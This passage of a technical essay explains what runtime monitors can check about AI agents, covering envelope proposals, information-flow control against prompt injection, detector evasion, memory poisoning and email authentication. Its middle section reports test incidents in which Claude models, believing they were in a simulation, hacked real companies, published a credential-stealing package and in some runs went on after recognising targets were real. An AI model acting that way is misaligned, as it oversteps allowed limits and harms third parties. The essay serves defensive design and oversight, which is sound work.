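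At 60 kilometres an hour, the same sequence takes about 200 metres and the car stops in time. With the same sensors, the fog's edge is therefore observable only when the car is slow enough. Designers can lower the speed limit in the ODD, accept a short drive in fog, or arrange for a roadside station to send the warning earlier. Vreeswijk and colleagues describe the earlier warning as turning an unplanned exit from the ODD into a planned one.

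### What watching a single run can enforce

The test so far has concerned a monitor that judges one moment at a time, but many rules for software concern a whole sequence of actions. The computer scientist Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch the steps of one run of a program and halt it before it takes a forbidden step. He proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

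In the technical sense used here, a safety property is a rule whose every violation happens at a definite point in the run and cannot be undone by anything that follows. "Never pay more than 2,000 euros" is a safety property, since the violation happens when the payment goes through. So is "send no email outside the firm after opening the personnel folder", provided the monitor records whether the agent has opened the folder.

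The reason is similar to the test of identical situations. If a rule is not a safety property, some run breaks it even though, at every stage, the run could still have continued in a way that obeyed the rule. If the monitor halts this run at any stage, it would also halt an obedient run that began the same way, and if it never halts the run, the rule is broken.

A monitor that watches an agent and halts it when it breaks a rule cannot detect a violation of "Every invoice must eventually be paid", because however long an invoice has waited, the agent might still pay it later. Adding a deadline makes a violation detectable, but halting the agent after the deadline has passed does not get the invoice paid.

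Rules that compare runs can't be checked from a single run either. Suppose a firm requires that its agent's offer to one supplier not depend on another supplier's confidential prices. If the agent offers 40 euros a box, that run doesn't show whether it would have offered 45 had the other supplier's prices been different. To find out, the firm would have to run the agent again with those prices changed. Checking a limit on an average, such as "no more than one payment in 1,000 may go to the wrong account", also requires records from many runs.

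Firms can often replace such a rule with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. For example, they could forbid the agent to email one supplier after opening another supplier's price list, though this would block some harmless emails. Schneider's limit also does not apply to a harness that does more than watch and halt the agent, such as one that runs the agent twice and compares the results.

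The theorem does not guarantee that a monitor can enforce every safety property. "Never pay a dishonest supplier" is a safety property because the violation happens at the moment of payment, but a monitor can't enforce it if an honest and a dishonest supplier produce the same input.

### The same three routes for an agent

The invoice agent's harness reads some values directly. The payment call contains the amount and the account number, so the monitor can always distinguish two calls that differ in either one. This is like a car measuring its own speed, but usually more exact, because a number in a payment call has no sensor error.

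Other values come from someone who vouches for them. The approved payee list records that a person in accounts checked a supplier's bank details, perhaps a year ago. The harness observes only that the entry exists. Whether the entry is still correct depends on how carefully the person checked and what has changed since, as with an old visibility report. The makers of driving systems distrust outside data because they remain responsible for the result, and a firm that pays the wrong account by relying on its own list will also find it hard to pass on the loss.

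The remaining values are guesses by a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories. It might estimate the probability that an email about a change of bank details is fraudulent. The formula for the least achievable error then applies, but a score of 0.9 can stand in for *p* only if about nine in ten emails with that score are fraudulent. Fraudsters can also change their emails once they discover which ones get through, so the scores may become less accurate over time.

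Even a weak classifier can be useful if the fallback is cheap. If asking a person to check an invoice costs 5 euros of staff time and a fraudulent payment would cost the firm 1,840 euros, the harness should hold any invoice whose probability of fraud exceeds about 0.3 per cent. Such a sensitive alarm would make a car unusable on a motorway, but an accounts department can tolerate quite a few held invoices. The calculation assumes that the person checks the hundredth held invoice as carefully as the first, which is doubtful given how badly drivers supervised Autopilot.

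| Route | Automated car | Invoice agent | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Its own speed | Amount in the payment call | Sensor error for the car, almost none for the agent |
| Value from outside | Visibility from a weather station | Payee list kept by accounts | Old, missing or mistaken reports |
| Inference | Sun's network, from lane markings and landmarks | Classifier's estimate that an email is fraudulent | Different cases that look alike |

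"In time" means before a car reaches the place where the limit no longer holds, or before an agent takes an action that nobody can undo. An agent can check a supplier's address after drafting a reply, because a person can delete the draft, but it has to check the address before sending the reply. The same attribute can therefore be observable in time for one tool but not for another.

The designers of an agent can therefore postpone the deadline, which a moving car cannot do. If they queue payments until Monday, the accounts department has the weekend to telephone the supplier on a number it already holds. A value that was unobservable when the agent made the payment call then becomes observable before the money leaves. Delay does not help with reading in the same way. Once the harness has passed a colleague's sick note to the model, the text can affect everything the model writes in the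 rest of that run, and the harness can remove that influence only by discarding the run.

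## Which agent conditions software can read directly

A monitor can check only the conditions written into the envelope. Since 2023, five proposals have suggested conditions to include. A harness could read some of these directly from a tool call, but others would require it to assess a person or the state of the world.

### What five published envelopes contain

The earliest proposal, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), applies to AI systems of any kind. It names five categories: the application domain, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could occur, protected characteristics such as religion or age, and the assets at stake. Heidy Khlaaf intended these categories to help auditors find hazards. An auditor can ask how a lending system might harm a religious minority without considering a particular applicant, but a monitor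 applying the same condition at runtime would need to know the applicant's religion.

The other four proposals date from 2026 and concern agents. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an envelope by its permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, regulatory rules and level of autonomy. In one of their examples, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction or file a report with the authorities, but it may not approve a loan and must never tell a customer that the firm has reported them as suspicious.

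*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also covers autonomy and actions, and adds the agent's business context and safeguards such as spending caps and logs. It sorts actions into twelve classes, roughly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a record is in the first class, a wire transfer is in the ninth, and creating another agent is in the last.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a care-home robot as its main example, so its design domain includes the physical surroundings, the state of the sensors, and context such as the time of day, authorisation rules and social norms. A separate "autonomy envelope" sets the robot's level of autonomy, its permitted tools, and how long it may act before a checkpoint.

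In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) suggest that in military planning, an agent should be trusted only for a stated role, such as advising or planning, under stated assumptions. They doubt that anyone can describe the conditions of a conflict in advance as fully as engineers describe roads and weather, partly because an adversary is working against the system.

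The table sorts these conditions by whether a harness reads their values directly, relies on someone who has vouched for them (attested values), or infers them. Some conditions appear in more than one column because they cover several kinds of rule.

| Envelope for | Read | Attested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI system | Interface an input came through, assets that a call names | Application domain, roles of the people involved | Protected characteristics |
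| Enterprise agent | Permitted actions, autonomy level, rules about the order of calls or a numerical threshold | Rules that depend on a customer's status | Subject area, rules about what a message reveals |
| Financial agent | Action class, safeguards in the running configuration | Jurisdiction, type of customer | Use case, autonomy in practice |
| Military planning agent | Rules that a checker applies to tool calls | Role | Mission context |
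| Care robot | Time of day, working sensors, permitted tools, running time, autonomy level | Authorisation rules, restricted areas | Physical surroundings, visibility, social context |

Most of the readable conditions concern the agent's own actions and settings. Most of the inferred ones concern people or the agent's surroundings.

Autonomy is a setting, but the setting may not match what happens in practice. Under the financial profiles, a deployment counts as tier 2 if a person approves every material action, and as tier 3 if a person steps in only when the system asks. A deployment configured to require approval each time still counts as tier 3 if the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex. The harness can record how long each approval took and how often reviewers edited or rejected a proposal, but whether they were really checking has to be inferred from those records.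 To test this, the profiles suggest occasionally inserting wrong proposals, intercepting them before they do any harm, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Documents can also differ from the running software. A policy may list an agent's access as read-only although its login can change records. For a monitor, the login's actual permissions matter more than the policy. The profiles label each entry by its source, such as a measurement, the configuration, a document or a named owner's statement, so that readers can see such conflicts.

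### What passes through the harness

The harness has to parse a payment call to run it, so a few lines of ordinary code can check the tool's name, the account number, the amount and the currency before the call runs.

Software can read some conditions more reliably than a person can. A criminal can register an email address that replaces a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical on a screen. The two letters have different codes, so software detects the difference when it compares the address with the approved one. Exact reading requires a fixed format, however. "1.840" means nearly two thousand in Germany and less than two in Britain, so a payment tool should accept only one way of writing an amount.

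Counting requires the harness to keep a record. If a firm allows its agent ten payments a day and runs three copies of it, each with its own tally, the copies can make thirty payments without any tally exceeding ten, so the harness has to keep one shared tally. Elapsed time is simpler because the harness needs only a clock and the run's start time.

The harness can also read which account opened the session. The account is good evidence of who gave the instruction, but a colleague could be using an unlocked computer. Because the harness receives or fetches each text itself, it can also record the channel, such as the employee's chat window or an email attachment. The channel shows how a text arrived but doesn't establish who wrote it.

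Tuan and Sanyal's definition of compliance shows how far these readings go. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the step complies with the envelope when

*a* ∈ Π, domain(*s*) ⊆ Σ, and every *φ*(*s*) and *γ*(*s*, *a*) is true.

Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ is the set of permitted subject areas, each *φ* is a safety property, and each *γ* is a regulatory rule. A run complies if every step complies. Software can check whether an action *a* is in Π with one lookup. Checking the subject area is harder because no field in a tool call records it. For example, an agent that may verify customers' identities but not assess their credit could use the same database query for either purpose.

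This condition does not include the level of autonomy, so a run could satisfy it even if the agent skipped an approval that its level requires, unless someone also writes that approval as one of the rules.

Tuan and Sanyal designed their envelope mainly to generate tests before deployment. Testers can judge compliance more easily than a runtime monitor can, because they wrote the scenario and know, for example, which customer is meant to be a money launderer. An envelope that works well in testing may therefore contain conditions that no monitor can check after deployment.

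### The gap between an action and its effect

Many agents have a tool that runs any command on a computer. This tool does not fit into a single action class, since it can read a file or change someone's access rights. The harness can read the exact command, but the command's effect also depends on the computer.

Suppose the invoice agent issues a command to delete everything in a folder called "old". On one computer the folder contains drafts, but on another it is a link to the firm's archive of paid invoices. The harness receives the same command in both cases, so software cannot determine from the command alone whether the archive will be lost.

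The harness can pass the test by first listing the folder's contents. It could also run the command on a copy and see what changed, although this wouldn't reveal effects elsewhere, such as an email that the command sends. If the command runs a script, the harness can analyse the script beforehand, but Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no program can predict the behaviour of every script. It would be simpler to give the agent a tool that can delete only draft invoices, one at a time, by number.

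Some effects depend on people neither the agent nor its operator knows about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case. Anthropic was testing whether its Claude models could break into simulated computer networks to retrieve a hidden piece of information. One model, Claude Mythos 5, found instructions telling developers at a fictional company to install a software package that did not exist. It then published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, a public registry for Python software.

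The registry was real, and anyone could download the package for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package copied that company's login credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic points out that the model did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

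A monitor that read every call could have enforced a rule against uploading anything to a public registry, because software can read an upload's destination. It could not have predicted which company the package would reach. The rule would also block harmless uploads, but an operator can accept that if the agent doesn't need to publish software.

Richard and colleagues give a military example in which the type of action is even less informative. A planning agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas, and to reassign the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force commits to its operation. A test that groups actions by type would treat both as unit reassignments and might try only one. If the plan and its timing are in a database, the harness can look up what a unit is doing before allowing the move. If only a commander knows the timing, the harness cannot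 distinguish the dangerous reassignment from the routine one.

When an agent makes a payment, the harness can read every digit of the payee's account number, but the number does not show who owns the account. Some banks will compare the name on the payment with the name on the account, which gives the harness an attested value it could not get by itself. This check would expose a fraudster who passed off a private account as the supplier's, but it might miss one who had set up a company with almost the same name.

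Even comparing two names can involve inference. Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a misconfigured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank is liable for a missed match even if a vendor supplied the software. The software had both names but still had to infer whether two spellings referred to the same person. Comparing account numbers avoids this problem.

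### Whether some checks have to wait

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available in stages. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock without disturbing anyone's rest. Before the robot moves, software can compare its plan with the instruction and the home's rules, and reject a visit planned for rest hours. The system can detect that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure only when it later checks current conditions, and it then cancels that visit. Software must wait until the robot is moving to check whether it will hit a resident who steps into the corridor.

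The proof compares runs that give a check the same inputs. Two runs can share the same instruction and plan while the room is open in one and closed in the other, so a check that uses only the instruction and plan will be wrong about one of them. Similarly, two runs can share the same plan and surroundings, yet only one may end in a collision.

The proof is convincing for the surroundings and for collisions, but it establishes less about intent. Bensalem and colleagues define their condition on intent and policy so that the instruction, the user's role and the rules fully determine whether it holds. They assume, without proving it, that the information available at the start is sufficient. Their condition also concerns whether the plan carries out the user's expressed intent, so the check would treat two employees alike if they typed the same instruction for different reasons.

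The order of the stages also fits the invoice agent poorly. When the employee asks it to pay the week's invoices, no one can check the payees, because the agent has not opened the mail. It can form the plan that needs checking only after it has observed some of its surroundings. Some facts about those surroundings, such as the firm's bank balance, are available before the model starts work. Because a payment is a single step, the harness can check the amount, payee and balance together just before it runs the call. Only actions whose effects appear gradually, such as a long-running command, need a further check while they are in progress.

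Bensalem and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They regard a single component that runs all the checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries, and they want those boundaries made explicit so that auditors can measure how often each layer fails. This makes their claim that three layers are necessary hard to disprove, because any successful design counts as having three. Their advice on auditing is still useful, but the invoice agent's harness should repeat its checks before every payment, since each email the model reads can change both the plan and the evidence about it.

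They also calculate how a weak check affects the whole system, assuming for illustration that the checks on the plan, the surroundings and movement succeed 95, 90 and 92 per cent of the time, respectively. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so they add up to 5 + 10 + 8 = 23 per cent, and the robot is safe at least 77 per cent of the time. If a faulty sensor cuts the check on the surroundings to 75 per cent, the guaranteed minimum falls to 62 per cent. Raising the other two checks to 99 per cent brings it up to only 73 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a firm that checks payment amounts perfectly does not reduce its failures to detect false invoices.

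### Agent, harness or outside service

The agent, the harness or an outside service can observe a condition, and each has different information. The financial profiles rely on the agent to notice when it is outside its domain. Under these profiles, an agent built for market research should refuse an instruction to work on margin calls (demands that an investor deposit more money). One advantage of this approach is that the model processes the meaning of a request, not just the fields of a tool call.

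Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which leading language models without a dedicated monitor missed about 12 per cent of plainly out-of-domain requests and about 71 per cent of those reworded to get past them. An agent may also choose the evidence that the monitor relies on. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent that tracks ships at sea decides which sources to query based on what it judges to be missing. When a new officer comes on duty, the agent passes on its observations and inferences without marking which is which.

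The harness is harder to mislead, because a persuasive email has no effect on code that compares two numbers. But it can check only against information its operators have given it. An outside service, such as a bank or a registry, has information the firm lacks but may not have the firm's instructions to its agent.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show what can happen when all of these observers rely on the same mistaken assumption. Anthropic ran the tests with an outside partner, Irregular, and its prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected, and neither company knew. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations.

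Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company, collecting login credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

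Mythos 5, which uploaded the package to PyPI, considered early in its run whether it was in a simulation. It wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the issuers of the network's security certificates and the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. When automated scanners began to install the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted parts of the test.

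An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the application was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, identified the target as real, and stopped. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better in such situations but cautions that these runs were not a controlled comparison.

The operators found out about the incidents late. The earliest took place in April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had not noticed anything. PyPI's security systems did remove the malicious package automatically, with no information about the test. All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, which it published while still arranging an outside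 review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

The models had a hard time telling from inside the test whether their surroundings were real, because simulated networks often include realistic details. A monitor at the point where traffic left the test network could have detected this much more easily, using only a list of the test machines' addresses. Any connection to another address would show that the network was not closed. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

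Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than to a failure of the models' alignment. That fits the misconfigured network well but Opus 4.7 less well, since that model continued after recognising that its target was real. The written limits were also incomplete, because Anthropic stated in the prompt that there was no internet access but did not limit where the models could look for the hidden information. If the harness had blocked every address outside the test network, the models could not have reached the real companies, whatever they concluded about their surroundings.

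## Reliability of a content source

The invoice agent's envelope requires each invoice to come from a reliable source. Judging reliability means asking who sent the content, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether it is true, and whether it contains instructions aimed at the agent. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A supplier's genuine, unaltered email may state the wrong amount, and an anonymous web page may be accurate.

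When an agent receives an invoice by email, mail servers and digital signatures can identify the sender, within limits, and reveal alterations. A monitor can read the results of these checks before the agent pays. A signature does not show that the invoice is accurate, so someone has to compare the invoice with a separate record, such as a delivery note. Whether a text is meant to instruct the agent is a matter of interpretation, so a monitor can only estimate this from the wording.

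### Claims about origin inside the text

Many messages describe their own origin. An email can carry a supplier's logo or a line saying that the accounts department has already verified it. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), which uses "envelope" to mean the labels wrapped around a message, points out that such a claim is part of the content and does not prove anything about it. In its experiments, attacks with realistic forged labels succeeded more often, even though the system prompt warned the model that incoming content was untrusted.

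*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a text claims about its origin, its position in the conversation (such as a user's message or a tool's result), and an origin established outside the text. If the same text could have come from either a tool or a user, no rule that uses only the text can determine which of them wrote it. Anyone who can write such a text also receives any extra trust the model gives to tools.

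A tool can use a secret key to calculate a short code from its output, and software outside the conversation can check the code to confirm the source. Someone without the key has almost no chance of producing the right code. A harness doesn't need a code for a tool it runs itself, because the source is already clear, but it does need one for content that passes through other people's machines.

### Authenticating an email's sender

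DMARC is an email system that lets the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, enable other people's mail servers to check whether a message is authorized to use that domain. An internet standard defines its current form (Herr (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*).

The supplier publishes two records in the internet's public directory of domain names. One lists the servers that may send its mail, and the other contains a public key. The supplier's server signs each outgoing message with the matching private key. When a message arrives, the firm's mail server checks whether it came from a listed server and whether the signature matches the text. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to succeed for the domain in the "From" line. If neither does, the firm's server looks up whether the supplier prefers that it deliver,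 quarantine or reject the message.

SPF checks only whether a message came from a server on the domain's authorized list. DKIM checks a signature that also covers the text, so it fails if the signed text is later changed. DMARC can pass on either check, so a monitor that needs to know whether anyone altered an invoice should record which check succeeded, not just that DMARC passed.

Passing email authentication shows that a message was authorized to use the domain, but it does not identify the person who wrote it. Anyone who logs in to a mailbox at the supplier can send authenticated mail. A criminal can also register a similar-looking domain and authenticate mail from it, so the harness still has to compare the address with the approved one. Honest suppliers who have never published the records that authentication requires cannot pass.

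### Signed provenance for files

C2PA, an industry coalition that writes a standard for recording the history of images and other files, uses signatures in a similar way. A camera or editing program attaches statements to the file, such as when and where someone made it, which tools changed it and whether AI played a part. The camera or program calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and signs the record with a private key. An X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, links the key to the signer (C2PA, 2025).

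The recipient's software recalculates the fingerprint, verifies the signature and checks whether the certificate belongs to a trusted signer. Any unauthorised change to the file or its record makes one of these checks fail.

If a supplier signed its invoices like this, a valid signature would show that someone with the supplier's key had signed exactly this file, but not that the supplier had delivered any paper or owned the bank account. C2PA states that its credentials make no "value judgments" about whether the recorded history is true. A thief who copied the key could make valid signatures until the supplier noticed the theft and revoked the key. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that viewers may take a credible record as proof that the content is true.

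A missing signature is harder to interpret. C2PA does not prevent someone from removing the whole record, and some software strips such data in transit. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) concludes that signatures can raise confidence in signed content but cannot classify all unsigned content. However, if a supplier has signed every invoice for two years, an unsigned one is a good reason to stop the payment.

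### One email and its labels

Authentication alone does not control what an agent does with a message. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) notes that an authenticated message may still contain malicious instructions. It proposes labeling the content with its verified source and checking that label again before any protected action. Security engineers call this approach information-flow control.

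The best-known version for agents is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which cannot send instructions to the first, extracts values from emails and other untrusted content. The software that runs the program tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy allows or blocks each tool call based on those tags.

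Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a similar system at Microsoft called FIDES. Each piece of data carries a trust label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people allowed to read all of them may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one email and Ben, Cleo and Dev another, then only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both:

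{Ana, Ben, Cleo} ∩ {Ben, Cleo, Dev} = {Ben, Cleo}

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker.

The harness fetches the emails and labels their text untrusted. The conversation is still trusted, because it contains only the system's instructions and the user's request. Adding the emails would make it untrusted, so FIDES stores them in variables and gives the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model has an isolated model summarise the contents. The malicious sentence may distort the summary, which is also untrusted, but the isolated model has no tools and so cannot send anything.

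The planning model then calls the email tool to send the summary to the manager. A suitable policy allows this, because the decision to send and the recipient's name both come from trusted data. If the planning model had opened the email itself, everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted, and the policy would block the message to the manager as well as the message to the attacker.

The confidentiality label can also block the summary, since the manager may not have received the original emails. Costa and colleagues suggest that a firm could enforce only the trust rule. Any disclosure would then have to result from trusted instructions, so the firm could assume it was intentional.

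FIDES can also make an exception for very short answers. If the isolated model may reply only "yes" or "no" when asked whether an email contains a meeting request, the reply has no room for hidden instructions, and a policy may let the agent act on it. The one-word limit restricts how much an attacker can communicate, but the answer can still be false, such as a "yes" to "Has the supplier changed banks?" when the supplier has not.

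### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent that adds every tool result to the conversation. They tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and chat tasks and plants instructions in the data. The task figures below come from GPT-4o runs without attacks.

| System | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Banking tasks completed |
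|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 75% | 99% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 38% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 64% | 65% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 53% |

The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues thought AgentDojo scored wrongly. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with policy checks. The excluded kinds of case include attacks that alter a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking confidential data. Excluding these is reasonable in a test of whether attackers can take control, but a reader may still act on a distorted summary.

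The labels in the experiment were also easier to assign than they would be in a firm. Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a firm does not know in advance where attackers will write. Costa and colleagues mention DMARC results as one possible basis for labels in practice.

Many of the failures in banking were intended, because the tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. About 44 per cent of the banking tasks required the agent to choose its actions according to what it read, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks. Paying invoices is more like the banking tasks than the office tasks. FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks with the stronger o1 model and 41 per cent with GPT-4o, so part of the loss in completed tasks came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables.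 Both models are roughly two years old, and the loss may be smaller with current ones.

Later systems have similar strengths and the same weakness. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that its system, TACIT, blocked all but one AgentDojo attack while completing about as many tasks as CaMeL. In the exception, a user asked the agent to book one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the policy allowed it to pass on public reviews.

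Labels can also spread too widely. If an agent reads ten emails and uses one, a cautious system attaches the labels of all ten to the result. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call. In its main test, this removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9 per cent of runs. The method makes agents more useful but replaces part of a guarantee with an estimate.

Labels are only as trustworthy as the software that stores them. None of the agent-tracing systems surveyed in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reported signed or tamper-evident records.

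### True content with an untrusted label

A trust label records the channel through which content arrived, which is weak evidence of whether the content is true. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) showed this with a memory system for agents that Karunanidhi's company develops. The attack added ordinary false sentences to the stored memories, such as a claim that a user had 15 playlists when the real number was 20. These sentences made up 1.2 per cent of the memories, but they reduced the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85 to 30 per cent.

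The system screened everything before storing it. Its filter caught 83 per cent of injected instructions in a separate test but accepted all 360 false memories. These contained no instructions to detect, and the filter could not have checked the number of playlists without already having the correct answer.

Karunanidhi then ranked memories partly by their trust labels. At the product's default setting, this had no measurable effect. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32 to 70 per cent in a collection where most of the untrusted content was harmless. In another collection, where the correct answers had arrived through untrusted channels, the same setting pushed all of them out of the results, and accuracy fell to 4 per cent.

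An accounts department has to act on untrusted content, because every genuine invoice comes from outside the firm. A rule to ignore such content would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the firm's ordinary business.

Content can also lose its label when an agent summarizes it. Karunanidhi cites work by Louck showing that an attacker can launder content through the agent's own summaries. If the invoice agent saves an email's claim in a note reading "supplier has new bank details", and the harness treats the agent's notes as trusted, the claim becomes trusted even though the email was not. The harness has to carry the email's label over to the note.

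### Guessing from the wording

A detector of injected instructions is a small classifier that screens each tool result before the agent receives it and drops anything that looks like an attack. Its output, unlike a label, depends on how the attacker words the text.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen attack detectors on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a language model to produce results certain to be harmless, then repeated the calls with attacks planted in the data. At their default settings, the detectors flagged between none and over 90 per cent of the harmless results. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the maximum score for an attack. Another detector flagged 30 per cent of the harmless AgentDojo results, which would have stopped 69 per cent of the tasks, because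 a single false alarm is enough to stop a task.

Liu then set each detector to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless results. The detectors caught between 0.5 and 82 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo, and between 3 and 100 per cent on τ-bench. PIGuard caught 95 per cent on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2 per cent on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand full BIPIA examples. The best detector on both agent benchmarks had trained on tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between that training data and the tests.

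Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 tool results a month, ten of which contain an attack. A detector that catches 82 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would find about eight of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 13 would be real, and the staff who review them would soon expect each alarm to be false.

Detection falls sharply once attackers adapt to a particular detector. In a small test in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), it fell from 19 of 20 attacks to none, so Liu treats the measured detection rates as upper bounds.

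Invoices pose a further problem, because an invoice is itself a request to pay. Honest suppliers also send instructions such as "Please use our new account from now on." Liu also tried two general-purpose language models as detectors, and told them not to flag ordinary requests between people. Without this exception, a detector would stop a good deal of normal business mail, but the exception would also let through a fraudster who writes like a supplier.

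### How well language models judge sources

A firm could instead ask a language model how credible each source is. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people and things, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. A criminal could exploit this by repeating a new account number in the email, the invoice and a reminder.

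Models may also use sources that they can identify as unreliable. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents in the style of encyclopaedias, newspapers, internet forums and fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to decline to answer if nothing else was available. When only an untrustworthy document contained an answer, every model used it more than 35 per cent of the time, and most did so almost always. The same models could identify the better sources when asked. The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, and reasoning models did best. The newest models in this test date from mid-2025.

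Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap in six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model read a workplace discussion that reported four sources' estimates of a figure such as customer retention, then gave its own estimate. The sources included a senior authority and an outside institution. One source sometimes supported its figure with statistics that were impossible for the study described. When the models reviewed that claim by itself, nearly all spotted the problem in the customer-retention case, although they did worse in marketing. In the discussion, however, the impossible statistics had about 74 per cent of the extra influence of valid ones. Telling the models exactly which checks to make did not solve this, because the models that became more suspicious of the false statistics also became more suspicious of valid ones.

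These experiments suggest that a model responds to how credible a source looks, and a fraudster can imitate a credible appearance. In most of them, the description of the source was also accurate by design, whereas the invoice agent has to work with names and logos that the sender chose.

### An honest supplier and a hijacked mailbox

IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, recorded 3 billion dollars in losses from business email compromise in 2025, more than from any other type of crime except investment fraud. In a typical case, criminals use a business's correspondence to redirect a payment.

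Suppose an employee at the stationery supplier types a password into a fake login page. The criminal uses it to open the supplier's real mailbox, reads the old correspondence and finds this month's genuine invoice for 1,840 euros. The criminal changes only the account number and sends the invoice with a note that the supplier has changed banks. A supplier that really had changed banks might send the same note.

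| What the monitor can check | Honest supplier | Hijacked mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Email authentication | Passes | Passes |
| Alteration after sending | None | None |
| Sender's address on the approved list | Yes | Yes |
| Trust label on the email's text | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Detector of injected instructions | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Purchase order for this amount | Exists | Exists |
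| New account number on the payee list | No | No |
| Who would receive the money | The supplier | The criminal |

The monitor receives the same information in both columns, so no rule based on these checks can tell the two cases apart. A better detector or a stronger signature would not help, because the criminal is using the supplier's own systems. Careless criminals leave clues, such as odd phrasing. A login from an unusual country would be a better clue, but the supplier's mail provider holds that record, not the firm.

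The firm can still decide what to do without an accurate estimate of the risk. If a telephone call to the supplier costs 5 euros of staff time, the threshold is 0.3 per cent, the same as for holding a doubtful invoice, so the firm can call every supplier who announces new bank details.

Calling the supplier helps because it adds information that does not pass through the mailbox. It works only if the firm uses a number it had before the email arrived. If an earlier email from the same mailbox gave a false new number for the supplier, the criminal will answer the call, and the firm again cannot tell a genuine email from a fraudulent one.

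A policy can use labels to require that the account number in a payment come from trusted data. A number taken from an emailed invoice then cannot reach the payment tool, whoever wrote the email. The agent can pay the account already on the payee list or leave the invoice for a person. The policy delays an honest supplier as much as a criminal, because the monitor checks where the number came from but not whether the supplier sent it.

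## Intent of a user

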